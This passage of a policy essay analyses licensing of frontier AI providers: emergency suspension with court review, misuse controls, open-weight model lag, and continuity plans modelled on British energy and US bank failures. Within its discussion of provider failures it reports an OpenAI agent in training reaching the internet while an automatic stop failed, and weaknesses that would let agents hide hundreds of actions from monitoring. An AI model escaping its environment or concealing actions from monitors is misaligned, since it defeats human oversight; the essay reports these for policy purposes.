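Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the letter, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's later draft bill added the court hearing described earlier.

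In the invented figures above, a day of suspension costs $200 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion, so leaving the model on for another day while waiting for a judge is more expensive only if the chance of disaster that day exceeds 2 percent. The continuity plan makes suspension cheaper, which lowers that threshold to 0.2 percent. An authority can therefore more often justify acting before a judge rules when customers are prepared for the service to stop.

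Courts can also act faster than their critics suggest. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. Requiring prior approval might delay an urgent suspension by a few hours if a judge who has the right security clearance and a technical adviser is always on call.

For a model that people already use, it is probably best to let the authority order a suspension on its own for a very short time, perhaps 72 hours, if it states in writing why it can't wait. After that, the model would come back unless a judge agreed to a longer suspension. At $200 million a day, a three-day limit would keep the disruption from a mistaken order to $600 million, compared with $3.6 billion for 18 days. The law would have to bar the authority from renewing the order on the same evidence. Otherwise,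 the authority could issue one short suspension after another and never face a judge.

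## What license conditions can do against misuse

License conditions apply earlier than suspension, which deals with a danger that has already appeared. They can make it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous model and give likely targets time to prepare. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

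### Protecting the model from theft

All the other conditions depend on preventing theft, because a thief can run a copied model without the provider's filters or monitoring. An authority could require Larch, the fictional developer, to keep few copies of the parameters and to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them, in addition to inspecting its security before training.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model and described five levels of protection. They thought it would take years of further investment to withstand the most capable states. This is expert judgment, and the report doesn't measure how many thefts each level would prevent. Experience elsewhere suggests that even very careful organizations lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that Microsoft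 traced to the US National Security Agency, which had been guarding secrets for much longer than any AI company.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic told the US Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation operation against it, according to Quartz (2026). If this allegation by a competitor is true, better security for the model's parameters would not have helped, but a license condition limiting suspicious bulk use might have.

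### Checking who the customers are

An identity condition would require Larch to find out who a customer is before offering abilities that could be used to do serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's software. This would deter some criminals and leave a trail for investigators.

License conditions are likely to reduce misuse at first, but people are likely to find ways around them, as they did with restrictions on cold medicine. Since 2006, federal law has required Americans who buy products containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, to show identification and sign a logbook. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that police found far fewer home methamphetamine laboratories after states and Congress restricted sales, but that the number rose again after 2007, partly because groups of people each bought the legal amount and pooled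 it. Mexican producers, whom the logbook did not affect, supplied much of the methamphetamine sold in the United States.

Identity checks on AI customers would probably have a similar effect, stopping amateurs more reliably than a foreign intelligence service, which can set up a convincing company. They would also take time to build, as Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality in June 2026 shows. If the checks covered ordinary use, they would burden millions of people who have done nothing suspicious, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

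### Tiered access

Tiered access limits this burden. Anyone could use Larch's ordinary service, but customers would have to show who they were and why they needed the model's full hacking ability before they could use it.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much ability a provider would hold back. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on two OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted weaknesses. Both models broke in on every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

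The simulated company had no security staff to respond to the attack, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't prove that these models could break into a well-defended real company. Tiered access depends on how well the safeguards work when they are on, which the test didn't measure.

The filter that Anthropic added after the Fable 5 bypass also blocked harmless programming requests more often. If an authority demands a stricter filter on the ordinary tier, more honest programmers will therefore apply for the restricted tier, and Larch will have to vet them all.

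### Monitoring and reporting abuse

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of an attack, close the account and warn the victims. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, calls a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them before Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organizations.

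An attacker who loses one account can try another provider. A license could require each provider to report serious abuse to the authority, which would warn the others. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and they file more than four million reports a year. An AI authority would need to set a high threshold so that its staff could read the reports it received.

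False alarms are the main weakness of monitoring, and tiered access reduces them. Suppose a public service has 10 million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and its monitoring flags 90 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else (all figures here are invented). It will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and there are too many for a human investigator to examine carefully. If the dangerous ability is available only to 20,000 vetted customers, including 20 attackers who slipped through the vetting, the same monitoring flags 18 attackers and about 20 innocent customers, which is few enough to investigate carefully.

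Monitoring also requires the provider to read or scan what its customers write. Lawyers and doctors may refuse to use a service that can pass their work to a government office. The law would have to limit which records the provider keeps and who can see them.

### Early access for defenders

The last condition would require Larch to give defenders the model before the public gets it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on using such models to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response.

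There is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities while Anthropic restricted who could use it. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so each additional partner with access increases the risk of a leak. A small utility may also have no one who can use the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends technical support for operators of critical infrastructure, which seems at least as important as access.

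Trump's order sets no minimum length for the stage in which only trusted partners have access to a covered model. A license could guarantee defenders a fixed period of early access, such as 30 days.

### How far these conditions reach

Larch has to comply because it needs the license. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a copy of a closed one, can use it without any provider checking their identity or closing their account. A foreign developer might need a license to sell its services in the United States, but it could give up its American customers and keep serving attackers elsewhere.

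A licensing authority can prevent a domestic developer from publishing a dangerous model by refusing permission. Licensing could also cover companies that rent out computers for running large open-weight models. Once a model is published, though, people can remove its safeguards, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

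Mythos-level hacking ability was unlikely to stay with one company. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense research institute, predicted that it would spread, noting that OpenAI had introduced a specialized cyber model and that a Chinese security company had reported progress on its own system for finding flaws. How much a license can reduce misuse therefore depends heavily on how soon comparable models become available outside the licensing regime.

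### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a new open-weight model, then counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored much higher.

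Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organization Epoch AI estimated on May 29, 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

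Individual comparisons are much less certain than the average. In Epoch's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before it, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it. The index measures general ability, so it can't show when an open-weight model will become dangerous in a particular field. If developers tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, the true lag may be longer.

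AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Together, the two tests give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

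The institute said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try hard to get their best performance. It also warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking ability to estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

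The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. By late July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had also completed it, in one of ten attempts, in a joint test by CAISI and AISI (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot published the model's parameters soon afterward. By that measure, an open-weight model had caught up in less than four months. But the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. They could also produce the most serious type of exploit for about half of 41 known browser flaws, while Kimi K3 could do so for none.

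One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If each attempt cost $50, a made-up figure close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost $500. But in a real network, the nine failures might set off alarms.

### What defenders can repair in five months

If a license gives defenders a model 30 days before its public release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, defenders have about five months before attackers can get the same ability from a model that no provider controls. A seven-month lag would give them about eight months. A thief who copied the parameters on the first day would leave defenders no time. Attackers can also try to get around the public version's safeguards as soon as it is released, so defenders get the full five months only if those safeguards hold.

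After someone finds a flaw, the software company has to write and test a repair, called a patch, and every organization that uses the software has to install it. The table uses invented figures of 30 days for finding the flaws and 60 days for writing the patches, and it treats a month as 30 days.

| Lag | Head start | Time before an open-weight model catches up | Time left to install patches |
|---|---|---|---|
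| 4 months | None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 4 months | 30 days | 150 days | 60 days |
| 7 months | 30 days | 240 days | 150 days |

Organizations often need longer than 60 days to install patches. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which organizations have the most reason to fix. Organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of these flaws, and about 8 percent remained open after a year. At that pace, the 30-day head start in the example makes a large difference, because it extends the installation period from 30 days, when little patching has been done, to 60 days, when slightly more than half is complete.

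In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days before. The attackers used one of the tools the Shadow Brokers had published. Hospitals often put off patches because they can't easily take a system out of service and an update may interfere with medical equipment.

Publishing a patch also lets attackers study it to find the flaw, so organizations have to install it before attackers can exploit what they learn. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The five months are therefore useful mainly for finding flaws and preparing repairs in private. Once a patch is public, an organization that takes 55 days to install it may be too late, however far behind the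 open-weight models are.

Officials have responded by urging faster patching. US officials were considering cutting the patching deadline for federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December 2026 the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organizations to identify and address flaws within hours. The Verizon figures suggest that most organizations were far from meeting these targets.

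Much of Haigh's advice can work even against flaws nobody has found yet. He recommends disconnecting systems from the internet if they don't need it, keeping tested backups and practicing the recovery of essential services. A hospital could do much of this in five months. He also recommends taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. That is much harder for a hospital whose only medical scanner runs on outdated software, and replacing the scanner could easily take more than five months.

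The head start helps much less in biology. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take several years at best. If he is right, 30 days of early access would achieve almost nothing, and an authority would have to rely on keeping the ability away from attackers altogether.

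### The dispute over open-weight models

On August 4, 2026, the White House told AI companies that its voluntary review would leave out open-weight models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the exemption covers Chinese models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it also covers American ones. Both articles relied on unnamed sources or earlier press reports.

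The exemption was probably meant to help American companies compete with China, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, criticized the arrangement because it "concentrates the uncertainty" on the few companies with closed models.

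The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says that the review covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and that open-weight models could come under it later if they make a breakthrough. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, an open-weight model that stays several months behind will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes. A fixed level of danger would be a better trigger. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027.

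Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He opposes banning open-weight models and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban. He argues that barring American businesses from using them would not reduce misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, makes the main case for openness. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one provider would. It adds that open models promote competition and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. The letter accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI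 signed after the letter came out, and that Anthropic had not signed. Money may influence both positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft, which also signed, sell the chips and computing power that open models run on.

The argument about defense has at least one real example. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, unlike a hospital. The figures on patching support him. An open-weight model helps a company with skilled engineers, like Hugging Face, much more than it helps a hospital that takes two months to install an update.

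The letter's arguments are stronger against a ban than against testing. Most open-weight models would pass a test for dangerous abilities and could then provide all the benefits the signatories describe. An authority would have to decide on the few that failed before they were published, because it could not recall them later. As far as misuse is concerned, there is therefore less reason to exempt open-weight models than closed ones, which a provider can still repair or withdraw after a mistake.

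An American test could warn defenders about a Chinese model, but it could not stop the developer from publishing it. CAISI and AISI released their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot made the model available and four days before its own deadline for publishing the parameters. They didn't need a licensing law to do this. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

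The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes allowing leading American developers to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. Hospitals and software companies would then know how long they had to prepare for each release, but the schedule would not help them if a foreign developer published an equally capable model first.

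## What license conditions can do when a provider fails

A hospital whose AI provider has stopped operating needs license conditions that keep the service running or give the hospital time to move elsewhere. Security checks and tiered access protect people against attackers but don't help in this situation. Which conditions help depends on why the provider failed.

### Six causes of failure

Technical outages are the most familiar cause of failure. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on June 9, 2025, a routine operating system update on OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network. At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25 percent of requests through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers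 quickly.

Too much demand can also cause an outage. On March 2, 2026, Claude was down for two to three hours for most of its users, and Anthropic blamed unprecedented demand, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026). That article reported that businesses using the API were unaffected. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026) noted that Anthropic had found some API functions failing, so some business customers may have been affected too.

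Insolvency is the second cause. No frontier developer appears to have gone bankrupt, but smaller AI companies have. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft that used AI to build apps for businesses, entered insolvency in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. It reportedly owed Amazon and Microsoft more than $100 million for cloud computing. A cloud company that isn't being paid can switch off the servers that a provider's customers rely on.

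A healthy provider may also decide to stop serving a customer. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it did not trust Elon Musk's businesses to keep to its terms. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then.

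The damage to Cursor was probably small. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of Cursor users' traffic, according to Cursor's chief executive, and that users could still reach those models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. A company that had built its product on OpenAI alone would have had 76 days to rebuild it.

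The fourth cause is a safety pause that a developer imposes on itself. After an agent in training reached the internet on September 20, 2026, OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a finished model, so the statement could be read as covering customers' use too.

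Customers do not seem to have lost service, however. OpenAI later said that it had resumed training and "internal inference" on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that the security changes affected research systems, which are separate from the ones customers use. During OpenAI's earlier two-week pause in August, work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But a developer that found a grave danger in a model already on sale might have to switch it off, which would affect customers immediately.

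A security compromise can force a provider to disconnect its systems while it finds out what the attackers did, and the shutdown can seriously harm those who depend on it. DW reported the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face without mentioning any interruption of its service. But Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, disconnected its systems on February 21, 2024, after an attack and needed weeks to restore the main ones. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported effects on patient care.

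The last cause is a government order, like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

| Cause | Could a license prevent it? | What could soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Sometimes, by requiring providers to test updates on a few servers first | A fallback that customers have practiced using |
| Insolvency | Sometimes, by requiring reserves and limiting risky growth | An administrator and a transfer of customers |
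| Commercial withdrawal | It could forbid a sudden withdrawal, but could hardly make a provider sell forever | Notice and portable data |
| The developer's own safety pause | It should not try | An older model that stays available |
| Security compromise | It could make one less likely | Clean backup systems and a second provider |
| Government order | No, and it gives officials another way to issue one | A transition period and exemptions for essential services |

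An authority should not try to prevent developers from pausing a model for safety reasons, because a developer that expects a penalty for stopping has a reason to keep a dangerous model running. The authority could instead require the developer to keep an older, safer version ready for essential customers.

Prevention is most useful in security, as long as someone checks that the work has been done. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A licensing authority could have required a second inspection to verify the fixes.

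### How large a reserve would have to be

A law could require Larch, the fictional developer, to keep enough cash to serve its existing customers for 90 days after its other money ran out. For Anthropic, a real company, this reserve would be about $1.2 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about $13 million a day. Anthropic's revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, so it could afford such a reserve.

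Anthropic's long-term commitments are far larger. In a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80 percent of this could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report, lists at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom. These total $413.7 billion, or about $113 million a day if spread evenly over ten years, which is almost nine times what Anthropic was spending to serve its customers.

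Estimates of the total differ. The public filing of October 26 redacts the overall figure, and MarketWatch estimated possible spending of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that MarketWatch's figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen, so it should not be compared directly with the Reuters figure.

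This does not mean that Anthropic is about to fail. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But it made the commitments on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing quickly. Tom's Hardware calculated that five of the largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

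No realistic reserve could cover commitments of this size, but it would only need to pay for the computing that existing customers use. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool, with less than a third of the cost going to serving customers. Someone managing the company through a crisis could stop training new models and use the pool to keep the service running.

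To make this possible, the license would have to protect the reserve from other creditors and require computing contracts that let a crisis manager keep the needed capacity as long as that part is paid for. The second condition matters because neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases except in a default, so a company that stopped paying could lose its chips.

Bankruptcy law already helps a failing provider keep operating. A company reorganizing under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code can usually drop contracts it can't afford, and most suppliers can't end a contract merely because the company has filed. United Airlines kept flying while it was in bankruptcy from December 2002 to February 2006. A provider that files early, while it still has cash, might also be able to keep running. The reserve is mainly for cases where a provider waits too long to file.

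### Fallback, notice and portable data

Control Risks (2026), a consulting firm, doubts that a contract with a second AI provider is an adequate fallback, though many organizations will say it is. It compares switching AI providers to changing cloud companies, because customers build their prompts, tests and fine-tuning around the quirks of one model. Procedures for recovering from ordinary computer failures assume that one product can replace another, but the best AI models are not so interchangeable.

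A hospital could test its backup by running 200 old cases through both Larch's model and the backup, then having doctors compare the discharge letters. If the doctors find serious errors in two of Larch's letters and nine of the backup's (invented numbers), the hospital knows that it needs extra checking on the day it switches. It could then use the backup on one ward for a day to learn whether passwords work and the records system accepts the letters. Larch's license could require it to help essential customers with such a test twice a year.

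The provider's own backup arrangements also need testing. During the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop the company had expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame. After the 2025 outage, OpenAI turned off automatic updates on the affected type of server and planned regular recovery drills. An authority could require such drills of every license holder and send someone to observe them.

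A second provider is also useless if it goes down at the same time as the first. dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) shows that this can happen. For some tasks, the best fallback is staff using paper forms, if they still know how to do the work.

Advance notice helps when a provider chooses to withdraw a model. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users almost no warning when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it restored the older model for paying users after complaints. A license could require six months' notice for hospitals and utilities, since a hospital that needs four months to test a replacement can't finish in 60 days. The provider would have to keep old models running for longer, on chips it could use for something else.

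Long notice periods can conflict with the conditions against misuse, because a provider that catches a customer preparing an attack must be able to close the account immediately. Cursor is a harder case, because OpenAI distrusted the new owner but the people who would lose access were ordinary programmers. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes that Cursor could also choose an earlier end date, so a long notice period for the company doesn't guarantee one for its users. A license condition could give end users their own right to notice.

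Portability reduces the work customers have to do during the notice period. Larch would have to let them download their documents, prompts, test cases, records of past answers and the examples they used for fine-tuning, in a format that other software can read. Fine-tuned parameters only work with the model they came from, but a customer that moves to another company's model can use the same examples to fine-tune it.

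The EU's Data Act already sets a rule of this kind without requiring a license. Since September 2025, it has given customers of cloud services the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice and to take their data with them. From January 2027, cloud companies may not charge for the switch. The Act probably covers many AI services sold through the cloud, but a right to the data doesn't guarantee that another model will do the job equally well.

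### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

A license could also require the provider to place a copy of its model's weights, or parameters, in escrow with a neutral company, which would release them if the provider failed. Business customers have long used escrow for the source code of important software. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Escrow would fill a gap in that promise, which may end if the company fails, just when customers need the weights.

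But the new operator also needs computers to run the weights. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips, and in practice 16, because it also needs room for users' text. If each copy could serve 500 people at once and 200,000 people were using the service (invented numbers), the operator would need 400 copies and 6,400 chips. It would have trouble finding them at short notice because, as Anthropic told investors, demand for computing exceeds supply.

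It would also need people who know how to divide the model among the chips, connect it to customers' tools, keep the safety filters working and repair faults at night. In June 2025 OpenAI took more than 15 hours to recover fully from an outage, even though it had its weights, its servers and its own engineers. An outside team with a copy of the weights and a manual would need much longer. An escrow deposit should therefore include the operating software and instructions, and the provider should have to prove that an outside team can start the service with them.

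Each model deposited in escrow also gives thieves another copy to steal. The escrow company would therefore need security as strong as the developer's, which few escrow companies could provide. For a model with dangerous abilities, the added risk of theft could easily outweigh the benefit to customers.

Relying on a company that already runs the model is safer and quicker. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude on their clouds and sell access to it. A license could require the provider to give at least one host a standing right to continue the service, with the staff and spare capacity to take over other customers. This would work well if the provider went bankrupt or its own servers failed, but it would not help if officials had banned the model or an attacker had tampered with it, because the host would have to stop as well.

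CNA reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes the three hosts as investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors at once, and warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A host that sells a rival model might prefer to move Anthropic's customers to it. The license should therefore set in advance how long the host must continue the service and at what price.

### The British energy suppliers

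A temporary administrator takes control of a failed company and keeps it running until someone buys it or its customers move elsewhere. Britain has carried out large-scale tests of both administration and the direct transfer of customers, in an industry where every company needed a license.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses the companies that sell gas and electricity to British households. For years it made entry easy in order to encourage competition, and checked applicants' finances only lightly. Some suppliers had very little capital of their own and funded their growth with customers' advance payments. Many had not bought enough energy ahead of time to protect themselves against rising prices. Wholesale prices soared in the second half of 2021, and a cap on household prices stopped suppliers from passing the increase on quickly.

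The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in *The energy supplier market* (2022) that 29 suppliers failed in less than a year, starting in July 2021. The failures affected about 4 million households. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers of 28 suppliers to new companies. The auditors estimated the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 for every household in the country, which households would pay through their energy bills. That is roughly £1,100 for each customer moved.

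Bulb, the 29th supplier, had about 1.6 million customers, too many for another company to absorb on short notice. In November 2021 a court put it into special administration, which aims to keep customers supplied, whereas ordinary insolvency aims to recover as much as possible for creditors. The government lent the administrators money to buy energy until Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022. The £2.7 billion does not include Bulb. In 2024 Octopus said it had repaid almost £3 billion of government support, so an administrator may temporarily need a very large amount of public money even if the final loss is much smaller.

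The auditors accepted that the price rise was exceptional, but concluded that Ofgem had let a fragile market develop in which consumers carried most of the risk. Knowing that a supplier held a license gave customers almost no indication of whether it could survive a shock.

Ofgem has since tightened the conditions. It reviews suppliers before they grow past 50,000 household customers and again before they pass 200,000, and it requires them to protect the money they owe for renewable energy. Since March 2025 it has set a capital target of £115 for each household that buys both gas and electricity, and a supplier below the target needs a credible plan to reach it. Suppliers can still fail. Rebel Energy closed in April 2025, and Ofgem moved its roughly 80,000 household customers to British Gas.

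No household lost power when its supplier failed. The suppliers mostly bought energy and sent out bills, while separate companies ran the wires and pipes, and the electricity was the same whoever sold it. An AI provider often runs both the model and the service. If it failed, its customers would have to get used to a model that behaves differently, and the new provider would need enough computing power to serve them.

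Finding the computing power could be the harder problem. Suppose Larch supplies 30 units of a country's AI use and its rivals supply 70, with the rivals at 90 percent of their capacity (these figures are invented). The rivals could take on only about 8 more units, or a quarter of Larch's business. If hospitals and other essential services accounted for 6 of Larch's 30 units, the rivals could take them all, but the authority would have to know who those customers were and be able to put them ahead of everyone else. Without that priority system, a rush of new users could bring down a healthy provider too, as high demand seems to have done to Claude in March 2026.

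### The bank failures of 2023

Banking regulators plan for failure in more detail. Large banks in the United States must write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the authorities could close or sell the bank without stopping the services that others depend on. A plan identifies those services, the staff and computer systems behind them, the contracts they need, and possible buyers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can sell a failed bank to another over a weekend, or run it as a temporary bridge bank until it finds a buyer.

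Silicon Valley Bank submitted its first such plan to the FDIC in December 2022. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next day they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. More than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and many technology companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. On Sunday the government promised to protect every depositor, and on Monday the bank reopened as a bridge bank. The FDIC later charged other banks about $16 billion for protecting the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

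In Britain, HSBC bought Silicon Valley Bank's local subsidiary for £1 over the same weekend. Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was about to collapse that month, they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with government support. JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic, another American bank, early on May 1, and First Republic's branches opened as usual that day.

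The written plans mattered less than the FDIC's legal powers, money and staff, who had closed hundreds of banks. No comparable agency exists for AI, and an office that had never taken over a provider would probably do badly on its first attempt, even with an excellent plan. The FDIC also needed up-to-date information that bidders could examine within hours. A rule it adopted in 2024 requires banks with at least $100 billion in assets to show that they can assemble this information quickly. An AI provider could keep a similar file listing its essential customers, the models they use, its computing contracts and the engineers it could not operate without.

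AI providers also risk losing most of their employees at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The board reinstated him within days. If they had left, OpenAI would still have had its weights, chips and plenty of money, but hardly anyone to run the service. A provider's resolution plan should therefore set aside money to pay key engineers to stay for several months.

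### Supervision without a license

The EU and the UK already impose continuity duties on suppliers to financial companies without licensing those suppliers. Under the EU's DORA, which has applied since January 2025, a bank must have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function, and must test its continuity arrangements at least once a year. The contract must guarantee that the bank can get its data back in a usable form if the supplier goes bankrupt, closes or ends the agreement. For critical functions, the contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

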